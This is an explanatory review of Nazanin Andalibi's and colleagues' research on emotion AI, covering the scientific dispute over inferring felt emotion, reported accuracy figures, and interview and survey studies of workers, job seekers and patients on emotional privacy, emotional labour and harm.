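# Nazanin Andalibi's research on emotion AI, emotional privacy and harm

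## What emotion AI is and whether it can infer emotion

Emotion AI is technology whose developers claim it can infer people's emotions, or related states such as stress, from data such as faces, voices, text or body signals. Many researchers call it emotion recognition. It grew out of affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in the 1990s.

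Nazanin Andalibi, an associate professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, studies how emotion AI affects people, mainly by asking those whose emotions it targets. Her school profile lists a National Science Foundation grant for her work on the technology's ethical, privacy and justice implications in high-stakes settings.

### From a recording to a decision

Call centres already use emotion AI. The insurer MetLife monitors its agents' pitch and tone of voice, according to *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by Ellen Cushing. Andalibi (2025) notes in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* that a product called CallFinder analyses the emotions of both customers and agents. The technical steps below instead follow a research system, which *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath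 and Mower Provost, 2026) describes in enough detail to trace.

A call center might use emotion AI when an agent takes a call from an angry customer. The software records the agent's voice (the input data), cuts the recording into segments of a few seconds and runs each one through a speech encoder, a neural network that turns sound into lists of numbers. A further layer converts those numbers into one score for activation, from calm to excited, and another for valence, from negative to positive. The network learned to produce these scores from podcast clips that outside listeners had rated. A commercial product might then translate high activation and low valence into a word on a supervisor's screen, such as "stressed", which is the emotion inference even if the agent was not stressed.

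The supervisor notices that this agent comes up as "stressed" twice as often as the rest of the team, and passes the agent over for promotion. This last step is hypothetical, but Andalibi and Karen Boyd found such uses proposed in patent applications for workplace emotion AI. The applicants listed promotions, firings and task assignments among the decisions their systems could inform, Andalibi writes in *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), an article that her school republished.

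The definition needs the word "claims" because nothing in this chain compares the label with what the agent felt. Andalibi has moved toward similar wording. In 2020 she and Justin Buss wrote of algorithms that "recognize, infer, and harvest emotions"; by 2025 she was describing a technology "promising to infer" affective states and calling its validity contested. She was blunter in 2022, when she told the outlet Tech Monitor that the technology was not accurately assessing emotions, according to a notice from her school, *Andalibi: Transparency and auditing is necessary to improve emotion recognition technology*. The 2025 wording seems the most defensible of these because it leaves the scientific question open and allows for an agent who is labeled "stressed" without being stressed.

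### Why start with the people being read

Andalibi's studies centre on data subjects, the people whose emotions a system infers or could infer. She and Buss explained why in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020). Andrew McStay, a British researcher, had already drawn up ethical guidelines for the technology from 100 interviews and a workshop with technologists, regulators and other stakeholders. He also ran a short public survey, but the interviews and workshop did not include data subjects.

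Andalibi and Buss argued that this was a mistake, drawing on an idea from science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies shape their technologies. In this view, a design results from negotiation among "relevant social groups", each with its own idea of what problem the technology should solve. A supervisor may see call-centre software as a coaching aid, while the agent sees it as a listening device. If only supervisors and engineers take part, the design won't address the agent's problem. Andalibi and Buss added that respecting the complexity of people's emotions could mean giving weight to what people want, rather than building systems that capture that complexity more accurately.

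Data subjects also have evidence that nobody else has. A developer can check a label against a listener's opinion, but only agents can report what they felt. However, interviews with agents cannot establish how often a system labels emotions correctly across thousands of calls. That requires measurement, and researchers disagree about what to measure.

### The dispute over expressions

According to basic emotion theory, which many developers rely on, evolution gave people a few discrete emotions: happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger. In this theory, each emotion has its own triggers, its own pattern of bodily changes and an expression that people everywhere can recognise. The psychologist Paul Ekman gathered the best-known evidence in New Guinea, where members of a preliterate community showed how they would look if, for example, their child had died (*Cultural differences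 in the production of emotional facial expressions*, 2026). American viewers identified the poses with high accuracy, and the New Guinea participants could identify poses by Americans. Supporters of the theory point out that researchers have replicated the recognition result more than a hundred times (*Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion*, 2024).

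Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the theory's most prominent critic. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on six emotion categories and found that people do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people expressed each emotion varied substantially across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation, and similar facial expressions accompanied different emotions. In a later Scientific American article, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett gives the example of a grimace that looks like pain in isolation but like triumph on a runner crossing the finish line. She makes the same point about voices, physiology and brain activity, so her criticism also applies to call-centre systems that don't analyse faces.

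Both camps accept that expressions vary, but they disagree about whether expressions are regular enough for a person or a machine to infer what someone feels. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing experiments that test different things. Showing that viewers can name a posed angry face does not show that angry people make that face. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that the field has failed to separate three questions: what faces people produce, how accurately others infer the emotion, and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. The hundred replications mostly test how people react to posed faces, while Barrett's strongest numbers concern what people's faces do when they are angry, so both sets of results can be right.

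Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) partly reconcile the competing theories in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*. They conclude that basic emotion theories mainly address how emotions evolved, while Barrett's alternative, that the brain constructs each emotion to fit the moment, mainly addresses what causes an emotion when it happens. Even if Ekman's side were right about evolution, that would not mean emotion AI products work, because anger could be an ancient adaptation and still show on the face only some of the time.

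Not all builders of emotion AI claim that it reads feelings. Picard told IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, "We are not detecting your feelings or your conscious experience." She said her field detects signals that an underlying emotion might affect.

### Three things an accuracy score can mean

When a vendor reports that a system is 90% accurate, the figure could refer to how well it identifies a visible expression, an observer's judgement or a felt emotion. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* shows how easily training data can blur these distinctions. Some programs learn from trained coders to identify movements of particular facial muscles. Emoreader learned from 72,800 images of actors. Affectiva, a company that Picard co-founded, had coders mark whether a face showed disgust. These programs may all output similar words, and developers often omit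 the details a buyer would need to tell them apart.

Visible expressions are the least controversial target. Even Barrett grants that the systems detect muscle movements. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) gives the example of a Canon subsidiary that fitted its Beijing office in 2020 with doors that opened in response to a grin. Such doors only have to detect the grin, whether or not the person is amused. Treating the grin as a measure of mood is more problematic. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) describes an experiment in which speakers on video calls reported far more anger in the condition designed to make them angry, yet their measured facial anger did not differ significantly between conditions. Facial joy did differ and was lowest when speakers were sad, but it did not distinguish joyful speakers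 from angry ones.

Current models do well at matching an observer's judgement of emotion. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a study of people working alongside robots, a model that interprets images and text described people's emotions much as human annotators did, with a mean semantic similarity of 0.860. In a second study, which compared the model's descriptions with users' own reports, similarity fell to 0.693. Users reported their feelings only after the task and may have rationalised them by then, which may explain some of the drop.

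El-Tawil and colleagues provide the most informative comparison for a call centre because they tested both speech and transcripts, and because one of their datasets, MuSE, contains unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. It falls when two sets of ratings don't rise and fall together, and also when one set is consistently higher than the other. The models in these rows were trained only on outside listeners' ratings of podcasts.

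| Agreement on the MuSE monologues | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech model with outside observers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Text model (ModernBERT) with outside observers | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Speech model with speakers' own reports | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text model (ModernBERT) with speakers' own reports | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Outside observers with speakers' own reports | −0.18 | 0.35 |

The bottom row shows that human observers could not tell how activated the speakers felt either, and judged valence only slightly better than the models did. So the models' weakness on felt emotion seems to come largely from the people who labelled the data, and a larger model trained on the same kind of label would probably have the same weakness.

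Results were better on a second dataset, IEMOCAP, where the speech model reached 0.53 for self-reported activation and 0.42 for valence. But the speakers in that dataset were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly judging as observers.

In the study's one real success, the language model gpt-oss-20B matched speakers' self-reported valence on MuSE with a coefficient of 0.8 when they talked about something personally significant to them. For trivial content, agreement fell to about zero. One reason for caution is that gpt-oss-20B also assigned the significance scores, and the researchers reviewed a tenth of them for obvious errors. Still, the finding suggests that felt emotion can sometimes be inferred, and that a single average accuracy figure does not show when it can be.

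In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had staff pose as chatbots in 2,148 written customer service conversations with 179 people. Participants' labels for their own emotions differed notably from those of outside annotators, but anger, gratitude and neutrality were among the emotions on which the two agreed best. Inferring a customer's anger from text may therefore be more realistic than inferring an agent's stress.

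### What a scowl is worth

Even when an expression is really linked to an emotion, labels based on it can be mostly wrong. Barrett reports that people in urban cultures scowl, at least partly, about 35% of the time when they are angry; The Decoder gives the same figure for the United States. If, for illustration, people were angry 10% of the time and scowled 10% of the time when they were not angry, perhaps because they were concentrating, a system that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong about 72% of the time.

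Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are then angry and 35 of those include a scowl. The other 900 contain 90 scowls. The chance that a scowl indicates anger is

35 / (35 + 90) = 0.28, or 28%.

If a system reported anger at every scowl, 72% of its reports would be wrong, and it would miss 65 of the 100 angry moments. A scowl is still some evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 10% to 28%. If people scowled in only 25% of angry moments, the lower figure Barrett gave in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, a scowl would raise the probability to about 22%.

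Context can improve this a good deal. If people are angry in 30% of moments during complaint calls, the same scowl during such a call indicates anger 60% of the time. A second signal can help even without that context. Suppose raised voices accompany 60% of angry moments and 10% of others, and occur independently of scowls within each group. A scowl together with a raised voice then indicates anger 70% of the time, though only 21 of the 100 angry moments contain both. The second signal helps less if both tend to share a cause other than anger, such as a bad phone line that makes people strain to hear and shout.

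A system could also learn how often a particular agent scowls while concentrating. But each of these improvements requires more data about the person: the content of the call, the voice as well as the face, or a history of ordinary behaviour. Collecting this data reduces the person's privacy even before the system labels any emotion.

### Would accuracy remove the harm?

Andalibi closes her 2024 article by arguing that emotion AI harms workers whether or not it works. If the systems are biased or do not measure what they are supposed to, workers are at the mercy of algorithms that others treat as reliable. Even if the systems work and developers fix the bias, workers still lose privacy and have to perform emotional labour, the effort of producing or suppressing feelings to show what a job requires.

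Inaccurate emotion AI can clearly cause harm. The Decoder cites a study by Lauren Rhue in which emotion recognition software rated Black basketball players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. A manager who relied on such ratings would treat people unfairly.

The claim about accurate systems is harder to test, because the systems that workers know are imperfect. A worker who objects to surveillance may be objecting because they might be misread. In *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, avoids this problem by imagining a system that infers inner states reliably and in real time, and that adjusts for differences between individuals and cultures. She thinks such a system is compatible with Barrett's critique, since it would need only enough regularity to sort states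 into broad practical categories, not a universal signature for each emotion.

In Prégent's examples, an ideal emotion AI system causes harm because its labels are correct. When someone apologises while still irritated, their softened voice and lowered gaze ordinarily convey a commitment to repair the relationship, and the irritation may fade later. If the system displays "irritation" to the other person, the apology fails. The same applies to a nurse who hides worry to reassure a patient, or a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling student. Prégent argues that such acts depend on what she calls epistemic friction, meaning that observers have only partial evidence of what others feel, so they interpret it in context and stay open to revising their interpretation.

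Prégent argues that even if customs adapted, as they have to other losses of privacy, any replacement would lack the original good, because people could no longer take responsibility for a stance before their feelings had caught up with it. That seems too strong as a general claim, since people might learn to think better of someone who apologises in spite of visible irritation. Her argument is more convincing where an institution, such as a call centre, treats the readout as the authority on sincerity or performance and the person cannot contest it.

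Greater accuracy would affect Andalibi's two harms differently. Loss of privacy would plainly remain, and probably grow, because a correct label reveals more about a person than a random one. The effect on emotional labour depends on what the system reads accurately. If it reads visible expressions, it still rewards a forced smile, so the labour continues. One participant in Andalibi's research expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office". If it read felt emotion, masking would be useless, and workers would have to change the feeling itself, which may be more exhausting, or give up trying. The claim that accurate systems require emotional effort therefore holds for those employers could plausibly buy soon, but is more speculative for Prégent's ideal system.

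Proponents can accept all of this and still answer that some benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a panel that brought critics together with Picard and other builders, lists caregiving and psychotherapy among the proposed uses. One panellist, Jonathan Gratch, works on predicting when customer interactions are about to escalate into conflict, which could spare call-centre agents some abuse. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) argues that the emotional changes of patients with depression are often subtle, and that a system that analysed voice or face might help staff notice a problem earlier. Prégent concedes that transparency could also protect people from someone who hides malice behind politeness.

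The medical case is the strongest of these, at least for a patient who asks for the monitoring, sees the results first and can switch it off. Such a patient chooses to give up some privacy and has no supervisor to perform for, so the second part of Andalibi's argument is much weaker here. It is as strong as before if the patient's insurer or employer receives the same accurate label. Picard herself has said that some current uses worry her so much that she holds back on things her field could do.

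## Interviews on emotional privacy

### Thirteen social media users

Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 US social media users for their 2020 study. Some cared a great deal about who would receive inferences about their emotions. A 58-year-old woman did not much mind that a platform might predict her feelings, but it would bother her "a lot" if the prediction reached someone with "direct power over me". Others objected to any inference at all, including a 20-year-old who said, "Good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy."

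The researchers recruited participants by sharing a screening survey on their own social media accounts and on Craigslist in Detroit and Houston, two cities they chose for their diversity. They invited 20 of the 100 respondents and interviewed the 13 who followed up. Nine of the 13 were women, one was a man, and most had been to college. All had posted about both good and bad experiences in the past year, such as a new job or the end of a relationship. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a platform had used those posts to infer how they felt.

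Participants thought emotions differed from other personal data partly because emotions drive behaviour, so anyone who knows how you feel can influence what you do. They also found emotions unusually intimate (one compared them to a therapist's notes) and hard to define, even for the person having them. Some participants worried both about accurate inferences, which could expose intimate feelings or be used to influence them, and about inaccurate ones, which are likely because emotions are so hard to define.

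Participants feared that advertisers might push expensive products at people who felt vulnerable. One participant with depression feared a feedback loop in which the platform noticed her low mood and showed her more articles that deepened it. Another thought less privileged people might pay more for insurance. The same participant imagined that in the year 2200, a machine's guess might be the only remaining record of how they had felt. A third pointed out that if an algorithm's advice went badly wrong, only the person who followed it would be accountable. For society, participants feared that companies able to read and steer a population's feelings could provoke unrest or help an authoritarian government.

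Four participants were less troubled. One of them, a 52-year-old woman, said she posted nothing "too crazy and radical", but she also compared undisclosed emotion detection to cameras inside the house. Her answers are consistent if she objected to the secrecy. Many of the others said they would post less or leave the platform. Because people often don't do what they say they will, Andalibi and Buss treat these statements as evidence of what people value.

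### Two more papers from the same interviews

*Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (Roemmich and Andalibi, 2021) and *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) both report on 13 social media users, almost certainly the same 13 people as in the 2020 paper. All three papers give 100 survey responses, 20 invitations and interviews that lasted 106 minutes on average, and the 2020 and 2022 papers contain the same table of participants. Agreement among the three papers therefore does not count as replication. Reusing the interviews is not improper, and Grill and Andalibi describe their paper as part of a larger project.

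In the 2021 paper, most participants disliked the idea of a platform using emotion inferences to support their wellbeing. They compared the software with the people who usually give such support, and doubted that it could care about them or draw on relevant experience. One participant who had been suicidal recalled that Google showed a hotline number in response to searches about suicide, and had not found this very effective. A minority were more favourable when they imagined the help going to somebody else, such as someone with no other access to support. The interviews took place in summer 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so these doubts about what software can offer are probably the most dated finding of the three papers.

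Grill and Andalibi found that a correct inference often felt worse to participants than a wrong one. "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it," said a 28-year-old woman. Yet she wanted advertisements to suit her situation. After a breakup, she would be fine with a yoga discount but upset by an advertisement for an engagement photographer. A platform probably couldn't make that distinction without knowing roughly how she felt. Another participant worried that predictions could become self-fulfilling if people trusted them, especially young people who are still learning to understand their feelings.

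Participants also wanted more transparency. One cared more about what an algorithm had inferred than about how it worked. Another said full disclosure would reduce their discomfort but not eliminate it, and a third wanted proof that the company's account was true.

### What emotional privacy means

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), a study of workers, introduced the term emotional privacy, defined as "privacy over one's emotions". Workers have less choice than social media users, who can at least stop posting if they are unhappy.

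Between June and October 2021, the researchers interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six said their employer used emotion AI: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine responded to scenarios based on monitoring they already experienced. A worker whose employer had security cameras, for instance, imagined that the cameras could also detect feelings. The interviewers avoided the words "AI" and "surveillance" unless a participant used them first, and kept questions about privacy until the end, so they probably didn't prompt the complaints about privacy. The researchers identified the six from the workers' own answers to a screening survey, and those workers could be mistaken about what their employers' software does.

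The paper explains the concept partly through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. Under this theory, an employee who tells a colleague about a divorce can still object when software reports the resulting sadness to management. The workers accepted that employers care about professional behaviour, but they thought the feelings behind it were none of an employer's business. One teacher said, "you don't pay me to have conversations about how I'm feeling."

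The researchers draw on theories of personal boundaries. Irwin Altman described privacy as continually adjusting how open to be with others, a process that fails when people end up with less privacy than they want. Sandra Petronio added that people regard private information as their own and expect those they share it with to follow rules. A social worker in the study was happy to answer a staff survey about her feelings, because she could choose what to say, but did not want software to infer them from her writing or body. Losing that control matters even when the emotion is positive. A teacher in the study didn't think anybody needed to know that she was really happy at work.

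These theories can lead to different conclusions. If most employers adopted emotion AI and workers came to expect it, the practice might eventually count as normal under contextual integrity, but a worker who says "It's my information" would still have a complaint. Roemmich and colleagues fear that the technology will shift social norms. In her doctoral dissertation, *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, Roemmich (2025) proposes human dignity as a minimum standard within contextual integrity, so that a norm would not be justified merely because it had become common. She also asks whether emotional privacy needs to be a separate right or a general right to privacy already covers it.

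### Smiling to comply and smiling to hide

The study's most original finding is about emotional labour, a concept the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced in 1979. The study describes a process that starts when an employer enforces a particular emotional display. One customer service representative worked under software that monitored her calls and video in real time. When it inferred that she was "not perky enough", it sent her a prompt: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" Some customers refused her help once they recognised that she was a Black woman. She had to stay upbeat with them too, so the rule was harder for her to follow than for a colleague whom customers treated well.

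Workers then put on the display partly to comply and partly to protect their privacy. The teacher who knew that software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons sometimes disagreed with an automated lesson plan. She controlled her expression and lowered her tone to hide this from her employer, and her composure also met the requirements of the job. Hochschild wrote of an "inner jewel" that even a demanding employer cannot reach, and workers can use emotional labour to protect it.

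Emotion AI threatens this protection because it is meant to infer the feelings behind people's outward displays. An immigration officer who imagined such a system feared it would identify officers who privately disliked new policies, and that they could lose their jobs. The teacher, who had worked under one, felt she was not allowed to even have negative emotions, because getting "a little heated" one day would lead to an investigation.

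The evidence for enforcement and masking comes from people who worked under these systems. The evidence that systems can infer emotions despite masking is weaker, because the immigration officer was responding to a scenario and the teacher was describing what she feared. The prompt to smile suggests the opposite, since the software would presumably have accepted a forced smile. Given the dispute over whether systems can infer felt emotion, many workers can probably still hide their feelings. But workers rarely know what a system can detect, and that uncertainty could be enough to make them monitor and control their own feelings.

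It is also unclear how much of this is due to emotion AI. Call centres expected cheerfulness from their staff long before they had software to check for it, and the study had no comparison group monitored by supervisors instead. The software plausibly makes the monitoring constant.

### Seven types of harm

Roemmich and colleagues used a list of privacy harms by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove to sort the consequences workers described. The table separates workers who knew of emotion AI at work from those who imagined it.

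| Type of harm | Workers who knew of emotion AI | Workers who imagined it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | A call-centre worker felt constant worry | A claims adjuster expected to be "a bit paranoid" |
| Autonomy | Call-centre staff had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs | A custodian thought only the individual should decide what to share |
| Physical | Monitoring drained a customer service worker of energy | A teacher expected anger at the device to raise her blood pressure |
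| Economic | Managers doubted a colleague's fitness for the job after a review that used emotion data | A social worker feared losing a promotion for not seeming happy |
| Reputational | No example given | A team leader expected software to misread her face as upset |
| Relationship | A healthcare aide and her colleagues asked why their employer didn't trust them | A media worker expected to feel "disregarded" |
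| Discrimination | A pregnant colleague felt forced to disclose her pregnancy | A manager thought the data could help "build a case" for firing someone |

Reputational harm is the only type for which the paper gives no example from a worker who knew of emotion AI, and it is also the type that depends most directly on inaccurate labels. The serious cases in the middle column are also partly second-hand. The healthcare aide described a colleague whose employer had complained about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. When the colleague explained that she was pregnant, the employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The aide's account suggests how emotion AI could expose a fact the software never inferred, but the researchers didn't hear from the colleague or the employer.

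The researchers thought some consequences did not fit Citron and Solove's list. Constant performance can estrange people from their own feelings, the burden falls more heavily on workers who face prejudice, and surveillance can discourage an emotion as well as its expression. They did not count the last of these as an autonomy harm because autonomy harms concern restricted choices, and people don't simply choose what they feel.

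### What 15 interviews can establish

Interviews like these are good for finding reasons to use emotion AI that nobody thought to ask about, and one account is enough to show that such a reason exists. One manager favoured using the software to build a case against an employee whom the company wanted to fire, which a survey about the benefits of emotion AI would probably not have listed. The manager also hoped it would detect "extreme" emotions in women.

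The interviews cannot show how common a motive or a harm is, which would take a survey. They can also miss some experiences entirely. If 10% of workers had a certain experience, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), and a random sample of six would include none about 53% of the time. This sample was not random, so the real odds are unknown. Roemmich and colleagues stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes, which makes it less likely that they missed a main concern, but they could still have missed rare ones.

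The researchers were also reassured that workers with direct experience and those responding to scenarios raised similar themes. This is weaker support than it appears, because people may bring the same general ideas about surveillance to a real system and an imagined one. Scenarios help explain why someone would object, but they are poor evidence of whether that person would be just as anxious after a year of monitoring.

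### Job seekers who had been through it

Cassidy Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi (2024) later interviewed 14 US job seekers who had already had interviews that used emotion AI, so they did not have to imagine the experience. These included asynchronous video interviews, in which candidates record their answers without an interviewer present. According to Andalibi's summary in her Interactions article, the job seekers worried that systems would make discriminatory or inaccurate inferences, for example by expecting women to smile more, and that companies would sell or leak the results. Some were distressed at having to show emotions in ways that felt unnatural but that software might score well. This resembles the emotional labour of the call-centre workers.

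*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of avatars in AI hiring, describes the candidates' complaints as procedural and interactional injustice. Research on hiring finds that applicants care about the outcome, but also about whether the procedure is consistent and relevant to the job, and whether they are treated with respect. A candidate could therefore get the job and still think the interview was unjust.

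The job seekers valued only the convenience of interviewing remotely at a time that suited them. Andalibi rightly points out that this does not require AI, since a recruiter could watch the recordings. But an employer with thousands of applicants might not offer recorded interviews without software to sort them, so the convenience may be harder to separate from the analysis than she suggests. Even so, candidates who like the convenience have not necessarily endorsed having their emotions assessed.

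### Does a false inference violate emotional privacy?

Under contextual integrity, an employer violates an agent's emotional privacy even if its software wrongly labels the calm agent "stressed". The agent spoke to help a customer, and using the recording to assess the agent's mood breaks the norms of that setting whatever the result. The label would not be a violation if emotional privacy meant keeping one's feelings secret, because it reveals nothing true. Thinking in terms of boundaries adds another reason to count it as one, since the agent may have to reveal something true to correct the label. The pregnant healthcare worker's negative emotions seem to have been real, but a worker the software had misread would face the same pressure to explain.

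Roemmich and colleagues trace part of the harm to what workers believe emotion AI can do, whether or not they are right. But not every such harm is a loss of privacy. If an employer recorded nothing and assigned labels at random, but told staff that the labels came from emotion AI, staff would still be anxious, put on a cheerful face and perhaps miss promotions. Because the employer would have collected no information about them, the case is better described as deception and unfair treatment. The term "emotional privacy" is more useful if it means control over whether others use data about you to infer your feelings. Damage to someone's reputation from a false label is then a separate problem.

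### How software differs from an observant manager

Managers infer emotions all the time, and few people would think that a manager who notices an employee's frown has violated the employee's privacy. One of the less worried participants in the 2020 study similarly said that people "make assumptions as a society all the time". If emotional privacy prohibited every unwanted inference, much of ordinary social life would violate it.

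The workers' complaints suggest some ways in which monitoring by software differs from being observed by a manager. A manager notices a frown now and then, can ask about it, and soon forgets most of what they saw. Software can monitor every call and keep the results, which employees often can't see. Andalibi and Buss note that people have some chance to correct a misunderstanding in conversation, but their participants felt they would have little control over how an algorithm interpreted their emotions.

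None of these differences requires a machine. One school employee in the 2023 study said her employer already kept digital records of emotions it had observed in staff. A supervisor who listened to every call and logged each agent's mood would threaten emotional privacy much as software would. Emotion AI is distinctive because it makes such close attention practical for everyone at once. A manager's occasional glance is acceptable partly because the manager's other work limits how much they can watch.

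### Who decides what the emotion was?

An agent might accept the recording, know who sees the results and still dispute the label. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that privacy protections and limits on use don't resolve this dispute, because they govern who may hold emotion data and where companies may use emotion AI, not who has the final say over what an emotion means. He gives the final say to the person who has the emotion, a principle he calls affective sovereignty, borrowing the term from a 2026 paper by R. S. Kim.

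Kim defends the principle on ethical grounds, whereas Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement. He starts from the labels that people would give to the same message or face. Suppose that half of all possible annotators would call a customer's message "confused" and half would call it "disappointed". One measure of this ambiguity is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree:

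D = 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

With n annotators, the same measure calculated from their votes averages (1 − 1/n) × D, which is 0.4 for five annotators. Small panels therefore make emotions look clearer than they are. A larger panel gives a better estimate, but the estimate approaches 0.5 rather than zero, so some ambiguity remains. Software that outputs "confused" with high confidence has selected one label without resolving that ambiguity.

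Inoshita then adds the premise that if a system cannot recover a quantity even in principle, nobody should treat its output as settling it. A scale marked in grams, for example, cannot settle a difference of half a gram. He gives the person concerned the final say because they know the most about the context and because a wrong label from outside can distort how they understand themselves. He does not claim that people are infallible about their own emotions.

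The weakness is that this ambiguity measures how much observers disagree, not how far their judgement is from what the person feels. Observers might all agree that a scowling agent looks angry when the agent is only concentrating. The measured ambiguity would then be close to zero, and Inoshita allows that a system may have some limited authority in such cases. But this is when the agent most needs to be able to overrule the label. His point about context supports the agent's claim better than the statistics do, and it would apply even if every annotator agreed.

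The principle adds something to emotional privacy, since control over data doesn't include a right to contest its interpretation. But the two could conflict if agents had to say what they really felt to remove the label "angry", because they would give up the privacy they wanted to protect. Inoshita's proposal could avoid this because it would let people reject a label as well as correct it, so an agent could remove "angry" without replacing it.

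## Surveys of harm and discomfort across settings

### What 395 people wrote about emotion AI at work

Surveys can give a rough idea of how common the interviewees' worries are. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed what 395 US adults wrote about the benefits and risks of an employer inferring their emotions. About half (51%) raised privacy concerns, 36% expected employers to accept incorrect inferences, and 33% feared unjust decisions, such as losing a job or a promotion. Almost a third (32%) saw no benefit to themselves.

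Respondents answered in their own words, so these percentages count only people who thought of a concern and wrote it down. A checklist would probably have produced higher percentages. Before writing, respondents rated 28 workplace scenarios that described mostly helpful uses, such as diagnosing an illness early, and mentioned no risks. The scenarios therefore prompted them to think of benefits more than risks. Since so many people raised risks anyway, the concerns are more convincing than the benefits.

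The most common benefit, which 31% mentioned, was that an employer might notice who needed support. Another 16% hoped for earlier detection of health conditions, 15% for better management of workloads and performance, and 11% for a safer workplace. One person with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought software might detect a relapse before they noticed it. Only 3% thought emotion AI could reduce bias against them.

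The same use often appeared as a benefit in one answer and a risk in another. Software that detects distress could get people help, but one respondent feared that a computer's mistake could put someone in a psychiatric ward against their will. Some people wanted warning of a dangerous coworker, while a woman with a felony conviction worried that a system would wrongly label people like her as dangerous. Many who saw a benefit said it depended on the employer's conduct ("if employers are fair", as one put it).

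Corvite and colleagues explain this with Toyama's amplification theory, which holds that technology amplifies people's existing intentions. They expect emotion AI to make workplaces more unjust, because companies put profit ahead of their employees' wellbeing. But the theory also implies that a considerate employer could do more good with the software. Their prediction therefore depends on how employers behave, which a survey of the public can't measure.

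Some respondents also volunteered how they would react. About 8% expected to change their behaviour, for instance by faking a smile, and 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting or withholding consent. One respondent who ruled out working for such an employer was already retired. Because respondents weren't asked what they would do, these figures don't estimate how many workers would comply or quit.

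### Were marginalised people more critical?

Of the 395 respondents, 289 came from a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and race. The researchers added 106 people from three groups: people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, and people who had experienced mental illness. Because the percentages above combine both samples, they aren't estimates for the whole country.

For each theme, Corvite and colleagues also report how many of the people who raised it had a marginalised identity. Of those who saw no benefit, 71.7% did. This seems to show that marginalised people were more sceptical, but the share in the whole sample was probably about the same. In the representative sample, 66% of people were white and 61% reported no mental illness. If those two characteristics were unrelated, the share with at least one of the marginalised identities would be about

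1 − (0.66 × 0.61) = 0.60, or 60%.

That is 173 of the 289 people. With the 106 additional respondents, the total is 279 out of 395, or 71%.

Against that benchmark, marginalised people were overrepresented both among those who feared discrimination (86%) and among those who hoped for more support (83%), so both the potential benefits and the potential harms may have been greater for them.

Corvite and colleagues report that only 36.7% of those who raised privacy had a marginalised identity. That would mean 127 people without a marginalised identity raised it, but by the estimate above, the sample contained only about 116. The 36.7% may instead be a share of all respondents, in which case 72% of those who raised privacy had a marginalised identity, in line with the rest of the sample.

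### The same people on mental healthcare

Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, also analysed answers from 395 US adults. Roemmich and Andalibi confirm in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, their analysis of the survey's ratings, that both papers draw on the same survey. Similar worries in the two papers therefore show that one group of people had concerns about both settings, and don't count as a replication.

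Respondents thought emotion AI might improve diagnosis and treatment, help patients disclose how they felt, and identify people at risk of harming themselves or others. They also feared wrong or biased diagnoses and false alarms about dangerous behaviour, and worried that misuse of the AI's inferences could reduce their privacy or access to care.

The main difference from the workplace concerned whether providers would listen to patients. Some respondents had struggled to get providers to listen and hoped an emotion inference would support what they said. Others feared that providers would rely on the software instead of listening to the patient. Both could happen in the same clinic. If a doctor has dismissed a patient's depression, a label of "depressed" helps the patient, but a label of "calm" leaves them worse off.

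### An experiment with 56 scenarios

Roemmich and Andalibi used the survey's ratings to find out what makes emotion inferences more or less acceptable. Participants imagined an employer or a healthcare provider using a computer program to detect their emotional state. The program analysed either their speech and text or images of their face, for one of 14 purposes. Each participant rated all 56 combinations of setting, input and purpose from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable).

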